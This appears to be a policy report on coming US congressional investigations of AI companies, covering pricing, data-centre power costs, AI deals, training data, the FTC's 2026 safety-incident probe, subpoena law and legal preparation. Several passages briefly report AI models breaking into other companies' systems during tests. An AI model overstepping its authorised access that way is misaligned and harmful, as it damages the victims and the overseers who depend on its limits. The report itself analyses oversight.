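Congress's inquiries into surveillance pricing mostly concern companies that deploy AI. In early 2026, House Oversight, under its Republican chair James Comer, opened an inquiry into online transport, travel and delivery platforms. According to Wiley's alert, *TMT Companies Should Prepare for Post-Midterm Congressional Scrutiny*, the committee worried that companies would "weaponize personal data and pad their profit margins". Senators from both parties also named airlines in late 2025 when they urged the FTC to reopen its investigation of the practice, and Pallone has since vowed to keep looking into how widespread it is.

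Wiley also warns advertising platforms, data brokers and analytics firms, which supply the data or software. A frontier developer would be exposed mainly if retailers used its model to set prices or if its chatbot sold things itself.

A list of prices can't prove that an app charges some customers more because it predicts they will pay more. Suppose two people request the same ride at the same moment, and the app offers it to one for $18 and to the other for $23. The app may have inferred from the second person's history that they would pay more, or the first person may have had a new-customer discount. To tell which, a committee needs to know what information the software used and what happened when the company changed that information in experiments. Contracts with the software's supplier would help show whether the supplier promised to find customers who tolerate higher prices.

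The law firm Wiley also expects questions about "algorithmic collusion", the allegation that competing sellers raise prices together by using the same software, without speaking to each other. Wiley cites no congressional inquiry into it, so the evidence here is only the firm's forecast.

The inquiries are also expanding beyond pricing to other forms of surveillance. After his August hearing on surveillance pricing, Josh Hawley began asking about networks of AI-powered cameras.

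### Who pays for data centres' electricity?

A utility that builds power stations and lines for a new data centre normally recovers the cost through its customers' bills over decades. If the data centre's contract doesn't cover its share, or if it closes early, households can end up paying. Democrats allege that this is already happening and that confidential agreements with utilities hide it. The industry can reply that a large customer that covers its own costs lowers other people's bills by helping to pay the grid's fixed costs. Both can be true in different places, depending on the contract.

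In December 2025 Elizabeth Warren and two other Democratic senators wrote about this to four technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and three data centre companies (CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix). In early 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, Democratic senators also asked large technology and data centre companies about the environmental effects of planned projects, and urged state utility regulators to protect households from higher rates.

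In March 2026 Trump and leading AI and technology companies announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment meant to shield consumers from electricity rate rises caused by data centres. Some Democrats said it lacked enforcement power. Warren and Hawley then asked the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, to make data centres report every year, partly to check whether companies were keeping the pledge.

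Republicans have gone further than letters. Wiley reports that House Energy and Commerce, under its Republican chair Brett Guthrie, advanced a bill to make large electricity users pay the infrastructure costs of data centres. The two parties therefore already partly agree on the subject, which would make a hearing easier for Pallone to arrange as chair.

The most useful records would be the power contracts, especially the minimum payments and the fees for leaving early. Companies will probably resist publishing them, since competitors could learn from what they pay. A committee might also ask for companies' forecasts of their own demand. If a company told three utilities that it might build in their areas and then built in only one, the other two may have planned power stations that nobody needs. However, state regulators approve most household rates, so a hearing in Washington could expose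 a bad contract but not change it.

The Senate Banking Committee could open a related inquiry. MoFo Tech reported that Warren, Richard Blumenthal and other Senate Democrats have asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to have a council of financial regulators investigate the debt that pays for AI infrastructure. They are concerned about the risk to lenders and the financial system if AI earns less than the borrowers expect.

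### Competition between AI companies

Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal accuse the largest technology companies of gaining control over AI developers without formally buying them. Companies planning a large acquisition must normally notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait for a review. An investment or a licensing deal may avoid these requirements.

The first kind of deal is a partnership, such as Google's with Anthropic or Microsoft's with OpenAI. The developer gets money and computing power, and often spends much of the money on the investor's cloud services. In January 2024 the FTC ordered the companies in several such partnerships to provide information, partly about competition for the inputs AI needs. A year later, FTC staff warned in a report that partnerships might lock in the dominance of large technology companies.

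In April 2025, Senators Warren and Wyden argued that Google's and Microsoft's partnerships with AI developers could mean "fewer choices and higher prices", according to *Warren, Wyden Launch Investigation into Google, Microsoft Partnerships with AI Developers* (2025), from Warren's office. DCD's *US senators demand information from Microsoft and Google about AI deals* reports that the senators asked how much the developers had paid their cloud providers, whether Google and Microsoft had exclusive rights to license the models, and whether either planned to buy its partner. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public. Such filings usually describe a company's most important contracts, so a committee could find some of the answers there.

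The second kind of deal is the "reverse acqui-hire", in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and either licenses its technology or buys a minority stake in it. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) listed six of these deals in a February letter to the FTC and the Justice Department. The table also uses Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026).

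| Deal | Reported price | What the larger company got | Known federal scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection AI, March 2024 | About $650 million | Access to models, most of the staff | FTC investigation |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Not in the letter | A licence, the co-founders | Informal FTC inquiry |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | Not in the letter | A licence, the co-founders | Justice Department investigation |
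| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | More than $14 billion | A 49% stake, the chief executive | None in the letter |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | A licence, two co-founders, research staff | None in the letter |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion in the letter, $17 billion in Reuters | A licence, the founder, the president, other staff | Justice Department investigation |

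The senators call the three latest deals "de facto mergers". Their best example is Meta's deal with Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Scale's largest customer, Google, stopped working with it after the deal because customers now saw Scale as part of Meta. Scale then dismissed 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors. This is good evidence that the deal worked like a takeover, but weaker evidence that it harmed competition, since Google and the others may have moved their business to Scale's rivals.

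Nvidia's deal with Groq is the most likely subject of a hearing, because it combines this complaint with Nvidia's control of chips. Senators Warren and Blumenthal opened an investigation into the deal in March (Senator Warren's office, *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt to...*, 2026). They put Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the main chips used in AI, at about 90%. Groq designed a different chip that runs finished models on less energy. OpenAI was reportedly considering Groq's chips, but the talks ended after the deal and OpenAI agreed to buy more from Nvidia.

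Nvidia's licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still license the same technology to other companies. The senators answer that the technology is worth much less to those companies now that the engineers who would improve it work for Nvidia. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the Groq story was "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

Internal records could help decide between these accounts. A committee would want the presentations Nvidia's managers gave the board about the deal, any earlier drafts that proposed an ordinary purchase, and Nvidia's messages with OpenAI about Groq. Federal rules require the agencies to disregard a deal's form if the companies chose it to avoid merger notification, so a draft that showed why they chose a licence could be very important.

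Blumenthal could probably subpoena these documents on his own, but that doesn't show that he plans to. He and Warren gave Nvidia until 3 April 2026 to answer, and Democrats have since turned their attention to smuggling and Jensen Huang. Law firms offer little further evidence. Morrison Foerster's review of Democratic inquiries from July to September lists no AI deals under the heading of market power.

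### Training data and private conversations

Writers and artists allege that AI developers copied their work without permission to train models, and privacy advocates make a similar complaint about personal information collected from the web. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all faced copyright lawsuits. Hawley held a Senate hearing on the copying of books in July 2025, and days later he and Blumenthal proposed letting people sue over the use of their works or personal data without consent.

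Courts have already examined much of what a committee might have asked about training data. In 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but not keep a library of pirated copies, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Such lawsuits force companies to hand over dataset lists and staff messages about where the books came from. A committee that wants to write a law could ask for the same records from developers that haven't faced such a lawsuit. Personal data would be a more original subject, because people usually can't find out whether a training set includes their old forum posts.

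Companies' retention of chatbot conversations has drawn even less attention from Congress. For several months in 2025, a court made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, because The New York Times wanted them as evidence in its copyright case. A user who had deleted a conversation about an illness might have assumed it was gone. A committee would ask how long companies keep conversations, who can read them, and whether the companies train new models on them. It would have to word its own preservation letters carefully, or they could force companies to store conversations that the committee thinks they should delete.

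Democrats have shown more interest in what user data companies give the government. Morrison Foerster reported that in early 2026, members of the House Judiciary and Homeland Security committees were investigating how social media companies responded to Department of Homeland Security subpoenas for user data tied to protected speech. The same questions would apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, because people tell chatbots things they would never post in public. A committee could ask how many requests each company received, how many it refused, and whether it told the affected users.

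However, applying this to AI developers is an inference from an inquiry into other companies. A lawyers' forecast in the National Law Review predicts that companies in general will face questions about "cooperation with the government's requests".

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas that an agency uses before deciding whether to sue. Each was more than 50 pages long (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency had said two weeks earlier that it was investigating the companies, as part of a probe it began in the summer (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

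The agency asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, but also for marketing materials and privacy policies. The last two make sense because the agency enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer advertised its products as secure while its staff knew otherwise, the advertisement could be deceptive, even though a model's break-in at another company isn't obviously a consumer matter. To call a practice unfair, the agency must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh the injury.

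On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but didn't name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day, and has warned them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

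A congressional inquiry into the same incidents would differ in several ways.

| | FTC inquiry | Congressional inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To find out whether a company broke consumer protection law | To inform new laws, oversee agencies or tell the public |
| Scope | Conduct that could be unfair or deceptive | Almost anything Congress could legislate on |
| Records | Confidential in most cases | The committee can publish them |
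| Possible result | A lawsuit, or a settlement that binds the company | A report, a bill or a referral, but no penalty for the conduct itself |

Arnold & Porter adds that a congressional investigation often damages a company's reputation before there are any formal findings. A committee usually wants the public to watch, whereas the FTC can stay silent for a year and then close the case.

A committee chair could also seek OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents from the FTC. The agency's confidentiality rules don't allow it to withhold records from a congressional committee, although it must tell the company when a committee asks for records the company has marked confidential. Asking the companies directly may be quicker, because their lawyers will already have collected much of the material for the FTC.

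Committees have some reason to be careful when they question the FTC about its AI inquiry. In 1966 a federal appeals court set aside an FTC order against the food company Pillsbury because senators had questioned the agency's chairman too closely about the case while it was pending. The commissioners were deciding that case as judges, and the AI inquiry hasn't reached that stage. But a company that later lost before the agency could cite a hostile hearing in its appeal.

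Democrats may be as interested in the FTC as in the companies. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must report incidents immediately. Anthropic, which is fighting the Pentagon in court, had told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thought the FTC's demand for testimony from Anthropic executives appeared to confirm this. People at other companies also received demands, which weakens that reading, but the FTC has not said how many it sent or when. A committee could ask Ferguson for a list of the demands and for any messages about Anthropic between his staff and the White House.

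## What can Congress compel, and how can a company resist?

Congress can demand almost any company record relevant to possible legislation, but it has no quick way to get the record if the company refuses. Committees and companies therefore settle most disputes by negotiating what the committee receives, when, and who else may see it.

### What the courts allow

Congress can compel evidence, even though the Constitution doesn't mention congressional investigations. The Supreme Court confirmed this power in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee was examining why Harry Daugherty, a former attorney general, had failed to prosecute people involved in a government corruption scandal. It subpoenaed his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. Mally ignored the subpoena, and the Senate ordered his arrest. The Court sided with the Senate, reasoning that Congress can't legislate wisely without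 information and may compel private people to supply it.

A committee's inquiry must have a "legitimate legislative purpose", meaning it concerns something on which Congress could pass a law. The committee doesn't need a bill, and Arnold & Porter note that it doesn't need to allege wrongdoing either. A committee that wants a developer's test records could easily meet this condition, since several pending bills would regulate such tests.

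*Watkins v. United States* (1957) set limits on congressional investigations. John Watkins, a union organiser, told a House committee about his own dealings with the Communist Party but refused to name people who he believed had left it. The Court threw out his contempt conviction because the committee had not made clear what it was investigating, so he could not tell whether its questions were relevant. It also said that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure". Congress may not hold what amounts to a criminal trial either, although it may uncover crimes while pursuing a proper purpose.

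*Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) is the most damaging case for companies. A Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed the bank records of an anti-war group, which sued to block the subpoena. The Court held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, barred the suit, and it refused to consider the members' alleged motives. An AI company therefore couldn't defeat a subpoena by citing "Lawyer up" or Ed Markey's joke about forests as evidence of motive.

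In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a dispute over House subpoenas to Donald Trump's accountants and banks for his financial records, the Supreme Court told judges to be stricter when a subpoena seeks a president's personal papers. For instance, they should check whether Congress could get the information elsewhere and whether the request is broader than necessary. An ordinary company can't claim this extra protection. But according to *Congressional Subpoenas* (Armstrong, Hariharan and colleagues at Holland & Knight, 2026), a valid subpoena must still be "no broader than reasonably necessary," follow the committee's rules, identify what it seeks, and allow a reasonable time to comply.

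A developer's best objection is probably that a subpoena is too broad. A subpoena for all 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would be much easier to challenge than one for the logs from three days in July.

But the company generally can't sue the committee, so it often has to refuse, risk contempt, and raise its defences afterwards. In *Bragg v. Jordan* in 2023, a federal court in New York declined to block a House committee's subpoena. The Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, feared that the committee would overrule claims of privilege, but Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries* explains that the court wouldn't address the problem before it arose.

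### Example: a developer refuses to hand over its logs

Suppose Richard Blumenthal's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenas the complete logs from the developer whose model broke into a retailer during a test. The developer sends a summary and withholds the rest as trade secrets.

1. Blumenthal rejects the objection in writing and sets a final deadline, which the developer misses.
2. The full Homeland Security Committee votes on whether to send a resolution to the Senate floor. A majority is enough.
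3. The Senate votes on the resolution. Opponents can filibuster, in which case supporters need 60 votes.
4. If the resolution passes, it either refers the case to prosecutors or directs the Senate's lawyers to sue.

The third step is a serious obstacle because Democrats will have only 56 Senate seats. In 2024, the conservative legal activist Leonard Leo refused a subpoena from the Democratic chair of Senate Judiciary, and the Senate never voted on enforcing it. Democrats might do better in a dispute over AI security, since Republican Josh Hawley has asked OpenAI for similar records. But even with his vote, they would need at least three more Republicans to reach 60.

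A simple majority is enough in the House, and Democrats will have one with votes to spare. So a House committee could win its floor vote more easily than Blumenthal could.

The table compares the three routes that can follow the vote.

| Route | Who decides after the vote | Example | Time | What the committee got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal referral, from either chamber | The US attorney in Washington, then a grand jury and a trial court | Peter Navarro, a former Trump adviser | 17 months from House vote to conviction, and nearly three more years for the appeal | No documents |
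| Senate civil suit | A federal judge | Carl Ferrer of Backpage | Under five months from Senate vote to court order | The company's records |
| House civil suit | A federal judge | Don McGahn, a former White House counsel | 22 months from the suit to his interview | A private interview on negotiated terms |

**Criminal referral.** Under 2 U.S.C. 192, wilful refusal to comply with a congressional subpoena is a misdemeanour that carries a fine and one to 12 months in prison. Section 194 makes it the US attorney's "duty" to bring a referred case before a grand jury, but in practice the Justice Department decides whether to do so. Armstrong and colleagues think this makes criminal contempt largely ineffective when the executive branch doesn't care about the case or sides with the person who refused.

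The Justice Department under Trump has obvious reasons not to help a Democratic committee, particularly if the missing records concern the administration. The government stopped defending Navarro's conviction on appeal, but the court upheld the conviction anyway in July 2026. A company fighting the administration, as Anthropic is, could less safely assume that prosecutors would leave it alone.

The department's choice may not be final either. Prosecutors normally have five years to bring such a charge, so a refusal to comply in 2027 could still lead to a case under the president who takes office in January 2029.

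The case of Ralph de la Torre, then chief executive of the hospital company Steward Health Care, shows how little a referral may achieve. A Senate committee subpoenaed him in July 2024 to testify about Steward's bankruptcy, but he didn't attend the hearing on 12 September. On 25 September the Senate voted unanimously to hold him in criminal contempt, the first time it had done this to anyone since 1971. He left his post days later, but the Senate didn't get his testimony, and prosecutors do not appear to have charged him with contempt.

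Under 28 U.S.C. 1365, the Senate can sue in federal court in Washington to enforce a subpoena, without relying on the Justice Department. If the company disobeys the court's order, it can face daily fines until it produces the logs. The fines are meant to make it comply, rather than to punish it for having withheld the logs.

Backpage, a classified advertising website, is the best precedent for an AI company resisting a congressional subpoena. In October 2015 the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, for records on how the site screened adverts for signs of sex trafficking. Ferrer objected that the First Amendment protected the site's editorial decisions. The Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to sue him, and in August a judge ordered him to comply. In September the Supreme Court refused to pause the order. Backpage then handed over many internal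 documents, which the subcommittee used in a damning report in January 2017.

An appeals court later ruled that the dispute was over and set aside the lower court's orders against Ferrer, but the subcommittee had already published its report. The case took nearly a year from the subpoena to the Supreme Court's refusal to block it, even though no senator voted against enforcing the subpoena. A contested case over AI logs could take considerably longer.

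**A House suit.** The House has no equivalent statute, but courts have let it sue after a majority vote. Its best-known modern suits were against executive branch officials such as McGahn, whose privilege claims slowed the cases. A company has fewer such claims, so a suit against a developer might move faster. Delay still helps the company, because House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends. If the developer held out until January 2029, the committee would have to start again, possibly under a Republican chair. The Senate can continue its suits into the next Congress.

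Each chamber also has an old power to arrest people who defy it, as the Senate did with Mally Daugherty. Armstrong and colleagues describe this power as effectively dormant.

### Which objections work?

Committees don't have a judge to rule on objections. According to Holland & Knight, companies usually have to negotiate with committee staff, and the chair has most of the discretion. Some objections give a company more leverage than others.

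**Attorney-client privilege** protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. Committees don't consider themselves bound by it because it comes from court-made law, and Congress sets its own rules. In *Mazars* the Supreme Court remarked that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long kept this privilege, but it didn't have to decide the question. Morrison Foerster notes that committees and companies can usually reach an accommodation.

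Attorney-client privilege wouldn't cover the developer's logs. A record that a computer made during a test isn't legal advice, and sending a copy to a lawyer doesn't change that. The lawyer's notes on interviews with the engineers are much more likely to be protected. Technical reports by outside investigators are harder to classify, because their status may depend on whether the lawyers hired the investigators to help give legal advice.

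If a company voluntarily gives a committee a privileged memo, people who are suing the company may argue that it has waived the privilege. The company may therefore prefer to wait for a subpoena, so that it can say it had no choice but to produce the memo.

**Trade secrets** have no general exemption from congressional subpoenas. Committees decide whether to publish what they receive, and the Speech or Debate Clause protects a member who reads a secret aloud in a hearing. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to assume that anything they give Congress will become public.

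**Security** is a better argument, because the committee may agree with it. Logs from the 2026 break-ins could show how to attack systems that their owners haven't repaired, or identify victims who don't want publicity. Few members would want to publish working instructions for a break-in. A developer could let staff read the complete logs at its lawyers' office and give them a copy without the attack code or the victims' names, so they could check that nothing else was missing. The developer could reasonably resist a request for the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because a committee could learn what happened in the test without them.

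**The Fifth Amendment** lets a person refuse to give testimony that might help convict them of a crime. Companies don't have this right, and it generally doesn't protect records that already exist. An engineer who ran a test could stay silent while the company had to produce its logs. Backpage's executives declined to answer questions on this ground in January 2017, but the subcommittee questioning them already had their emails. A committee can also ask a court to make a witness testify under immunity, which stops prosecutors from using the testimony against that person. Members have to be careful, since immunity can ruin a later prosecution.

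**Negotiated limits** usually help a company more than any of these arguments. The two sides can agree on dates, search terms, whose emails to search first, and where staff may read the most sensitive material. *A Wave of Congressional Investigations Is Coming* (Southwell and Smith, 2026) suggests that voluntary briefings or limited document productions can make a subpoena less likely. But the agreement may not last, because a court would probably not stop a chair from breaking a promise of confidentiality.

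The *Navarro* ruling also gives companies a reason to negotiate. Navarro refused to produce documents, list what he was withholding, or appear. The appeals court held that a deliberate refusal counts as wilful even if the person believes the law excuses it. A developer that produces most of the logs and explains each gap would be in a far stronger position than one that refuses everything on a legal theory that a judge later rejects.

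### Lies and missing records

Some executives may face more danger from what they tell a committee than from what they refuse to tell it. Three kinds of criminal law apply:

- **False statements (18 U.S.C. 1001):** it is a crime to knowingly and wilfully tell a committee investigation something false that matters to it. The person doesn't need to be under oath, so the law can cover letters and voluntary interviews.
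- **Perjury (18 U.S.C. 1621):** this covers wilful lies under oath about something important, at a hearing or in a deposition.
- **Obstruction (18 U.S.C. 1505 and 1512):** these laws cover corruptly impeding a congressional inquiry, including by destroying or hiding documents.

The first two carry up to five years in prison, as does obstruction under section 1505. Destroying records under section 1512 can bring up to 20 years. All of these penalties are much harsher than the penalty for contempt.

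Michael Cohen, once Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to Congress. He had sent two committees a written statement that understated how long Trump's company had pursued a building project in Moscow. An AI company could similarly misstate, in a letter, when it first learned of a security incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their public accounts between July and September. An honest error isn't a crime, but a company that repeats an account after its own staff have corrected it will find it harder to claim the error was honest.

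Section 1001 covers only investigations under the authority of a committee or another body of Congress. A false answer to Greg Casar's August letter might therefore fall outside the statute because no committee sent it, while the same answer to a committee chair in January could be a crime.

Preservation letters from the minority work similarly. When Robert Garcia asked Trump's family and officials in November to keep documents, the White House counsel, Will Scharf, replied that Democrats weren't yet in the majority and couldn't compel compliance, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). Scharf was right that they couldn't compel compliance, but section 1512 can apply before an official proceeding begins. An AI company that deleted its test logs in December to keep them from a committee it expected to request them in January could be guilty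 of obstruction. A company that deleted them on its normal schedule, without that intent, probably would not be, although the letter would make its explanation less believable.

The Justice Department would have to bring these cases too. As with contempt, a later administration might do so if this one doesn't.

### The Justice Department's memo on private advisers

On 10 August 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, published an opinion on executive privilege. This privilege lets a president keep some communications from Congress and the courts so that advisers can speak freely. The opinion, Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026), extends it to "anyone the President consults outside the Executive Branch", which could include the head of an AI company. The communication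 must meet three conditions:

1. It relates to official decisions by the president.
2. It involves or reflects communications with the president or his direct advisers.
3. It is confidential.

The table applies the conditions to records that committees might want from AI companies.

| Record | Would the privilege cover it? |
|---|---|
| Any private advice from Jensen Huang to Trump on chip exports | Probably, on the memo's reasoning |
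| Trump's calls to Huang about returning to Nvidia | Doubtful: the decision belonged to the company's board, and Trump has talked publicly about his role |
| Nvidia's correspondence with Jeffrey Kessler at the Commerce Department | Probably not, since Kessler works for an agency, unless it reflects talks with the president or his direct advisers |
| A developer's logs of a failed test | No |

The third answer is less certain than it looks. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *DOJ’s Office of Legal Counsel Memo on Executive Privilege* (2026) warns that parts of the opinion seem to extend its reasoning to the deliberative process privilege, which covers agencies' internal discussions before a decision. If the administration took that view, it could also try to withhold companies' exchanges with the Commerce Department or the Pentagon.

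The opinion relies heavily on historical examples, such as Andrew Jackson's informal "Kitchen Cabinet" and J.P. Morgan's advice to Grover Cleveland on a gold shortage. These examples show that presidents sought private advice, but not that they could keep it from Congress. Still, presidents do need outside expertise, and an executive might speak less frankly to Trump if Congress could read the conversation a year later.

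Executive Functions' *OLC’s Strange Opinion on Private Advisers* makes this criticism and a more serious one. The opinion says that courts have recognised the privilege for private advisers, but no court has ruled that it applies to them. In the leading appeals court decision, *In re Sealed Case* (1997), the court didn't consider the question and warned judges to read the privilege narrowly. Even where the privilege applies, Congress or a court can sometimes overcome it by showing sufficient need.

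Executive Functions also predicts that the memo will carry no weight with Democrats or judges. Jonathan Shaub, a law professor who once worked in the office, agrees that no court has directly tested the question, but says in Axios' *DOJ seeks to shield Trump advisers from Dem probes* (2026) that the memo could still be "a pretty significant weapon" for the administration against inquiries into private parties. Both views are plausible, because the memo may never persuade a judge, but it sets the position for the rest of the government, and a two-year dispute could be enough to defeat a House committee.

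A company can't invoke executive privilege on its own, because *Navarro* held that only the president, or someone he authorises, may do so. David Super, a law professor, told Talking Points Memo (*OLC’s New Opinion on Executive Privilege Is a ‘Devious Tactic’*, 2026) that Trump would presumably send a letter claiming privilege over a company executive's testimony. Without such a letter, an executive who cites the OLC opinion is no better protected than one who refuses to answer.

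OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta, SpaceX and Apple either declined to comment on the memo when it came out or did not reply to Semafor (*Tech companies mum on Trump executive privilege memo*, 2026).

### Between the White House and a committee

On 20 November Trump went further with an executive order for federal contractors and subcontractors. According to Sidley's *A Rock and a Hard Place* (2026), when Congress asks about their communications or work with the executive branch, they must notify the White House and the agency that hired them, coordinate the response with both, and withhold whatever either considers privileged. If they don't, they could lose their contracts or their right to bid for new ones. The White House says it is protecting its privileges from members of Congress who harass contractors.

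The order matters to OpenAI, Google and xAI, which have all had Pentagon contracts. It may affect even a request for test logs, which are not privileged, if the logs concern a model the company supplied to the government. Sidley points out that the order doesn't say how quickly officials must answer, so a slow reply from the White House could make a company miss a committee's deadline.

Jamie Raskin and Blumenthal responded in a letter on 3 December (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026), calling the order criminal witness intimidation and threatening officials with civil lawsuits under the federal racketeering law. They say it punishes contractors for cooperating without the president's "prior approval and consent", a stronger restriction than the duties Sidley describes. They make a good point about the intimidation law, under which threatening a witness can be illegal even if the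 testimony is not "free of a claim of privilege".

Their case against Trump personally is weaker. They cite *Clinton v. Jones* (1997) to show that a president can face a civil suit, but that case concerned conduct before Bill Clinton took office. The Supreme Court held in *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) that presidents are immune from damages for official acts, and signing an executive order is almost certainly an official act. A suit to stop other officials from enforcing the order would have a better chance.

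For now, a contractor must choose between an immediate threat to its business and later contempt proceedings, as Tillipman (2026) describes in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*. The White House has the advantage because an agency could move against a contract long before a contempt case reached a verdict, and Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. But a company that obeyed the White House could still face a civil suit, a hostile hearing, and prosecution under the next president.

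These pressures differ between companies. Anthropic has less Pentagon business to lose, because the Pentagon has already declared it a supply-chain risk. Nvidia needs export licences, which the administration controls, although the order doesn't mention them.

The safest course is probably to produce everything that nobody claims is privileged, ask the White House to put any claim in writing, and tell the committee exactly what is missing. The White House and the committee can then dispute the rest. The company might still end up in court, because neither it nor the White House can generally sue a committee. To block compliance, the White House would have to sue the company, as Trump sued his accountants in *Mazars*. The House issued its first subpoena in that case in April 2019, and the accountants began handing over records in September 2022.

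In an older precedent involving a technology company, a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T in 1976 for letters in which the government asked it to help with wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, so the Justice Department sued to stop it. The appeals court avoided choosing a winner and told Congress and the executive branch to negotiate. They couldn't agree, so the court had to step in again the next year.

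## How do lawyers advise AI companies to prepare?

Law firms tell companies to prepare before a committee contacts them, because afterwards the deadline is short and the press may already have the committee's letter. Most of the advice would apply equally to a drug company. AI developers differ mainly in how many records they hold and how hard those records are for outsiders to read.

### Before a letter arrives

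A company first has to guess what a committee would ask about. Foley & Lardner tells clients to consider not only whether they have broken a law but also whether a committee "could plausibly build a public narrative" around their conduct. Quinn Emanuel suggests listing every contract, grant, permit and data-sharing arrangement with the government. For example, an AI developer whose model helps an agency handle benefit claims might have to explain how it trained and tested that model, even if nobody had accused it of wrongdoing.

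The next task is to review past dealings with officials. Skadden's *Preparing For Post-Midterm Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) recommends checking that donations and lobbying were legal and reviewing the records a subpoena would reach, since lawful conduct can still produce embarrassing ones. If the review finds something worrying, the company can talk to the employees involved or open a formal internal investigation. Skadden leans towards the formal option when an inquiry is likely, because the company can use its findings to negotiate a narrower subpoena. As an example of what committees want to know, Morrison Foerster cites two House Democrats who asked corporate sponsors of the country's 250th anniversary celebrations how organisers had solicited them, what access to officials they got, and what business they had before the government.

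Siskel and colleagues warn that investigators increasingly want text messages and encrypted chats as well as emails, and that a casual exchange can look very different at a hearing. Morgan Lewis advises companies to check how quickly they can start a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting records that investigators may want. At an AI developer, the hold has to cover test logs, which software may delete automatically to save storage.

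Nearly every firm recommends putting lawyers, lobbyists and press officers on one team. Siskel and colleagues explain that a legal strategy that limits disclosure may prolong a damaging public fight, while a quick political fix can cause trouble with regulators or in court. None of the firms lists safety researchers as team members, although Quinn Emanuel includes IT staff and "relevant business units". An AI developer would need its researchers on the team, because a lawyer reading a test log may not be able to tell a real break-in from a simulated one.

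Quinn Emanuel also advises companies to work out early who might have to testify and prepare them for private interviews as well as public hearings. The firm asks whether any employee's interests differ from the company's. For instance, an engineer who warned about a test and the manager who overruled the warning may each need their own lawyer.

Finally, Foley recommends that companies watch for signals in committee statements, hearing schedules, public letters and calls from staff. The tracker kept by Hendrix and Jackson is free and covers many of the public statements. Calls from staff are harder to follow without a lobbyist, and Foley may benefit from this advice because it employs lobbyists.

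### Contact with both parties

Foley treats lobbying as part of risk management. It argues that committees sometimes start with incomplete information, and that staff who already know a company are more likely to begin with a serious conversation than a public accusation. The company can then correct a mistake before members repeat it. A company that knows only one party loses much of this benefit when the majority changes. Foley denies that this is an effort to "lobby away" a problem and admits that a company may still face scrutiny.

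The panel at WilmerHale's September event included an oversight lawyer from each party. Panellists noted that majorities change and that a company's behaviour in one inquiry can affect how committee staff treat it in the next. They also warned against briefing a committee before establishing the facts, because incomplete or wrong information damages the company's credibility.

But lobbying can attract investigators. Skadden expects committees to target companies that lobbied heavily to change policy or to win approval for a deal. Democrats are now investigating Nvidia's extensive contact with the Trump administration. Foley's advice therefore works best for a company that wouldn't mind its meeting notes becoming public. Foley offers no evidence that companies with relationships in both parties face fewer investigations.

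### Voluntary commitments

WilmerHale tells AI companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that each one is consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, and with their duties under state and local law.

According to the law firm Mintz (2026), seven companies reportedly signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, agreeing in principle to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centres need. If one of them later asked a state regulator to spread the cost of a new power line across all customers, a committee could compare that request with the pledge at a hearing, and an attorney general could ask whether the company had misled the public.

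Promises about safety carry the same risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state seek penalties if they don't follow it.

A company can act on WilmerHale's warning by keeping its promises, or by making fewer and vaguer ones. The second is easier but would probably be bad for the public, since many of developers' safety commitments are still voluntary.

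### Why keep one account of the facts?

Morrison Foerster advises companies to "keep one fact record" because other investigators will read whatever Congress publishes. The firm thinks committee reports could help plaintiffs' lawyers and state attorneys general. A plaintiff usually has to get past a motion to dismiss before seeing a company's internal emails. If a committee has already published them, the plaintiff can quote them in the first filing.

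A developer might tell a committee that it learned of an incident in May after telling its investors it learned in July. Even if one date was an honest mistake, attention may shift to the discrepancy, and the company may have to explain it to several agencies.

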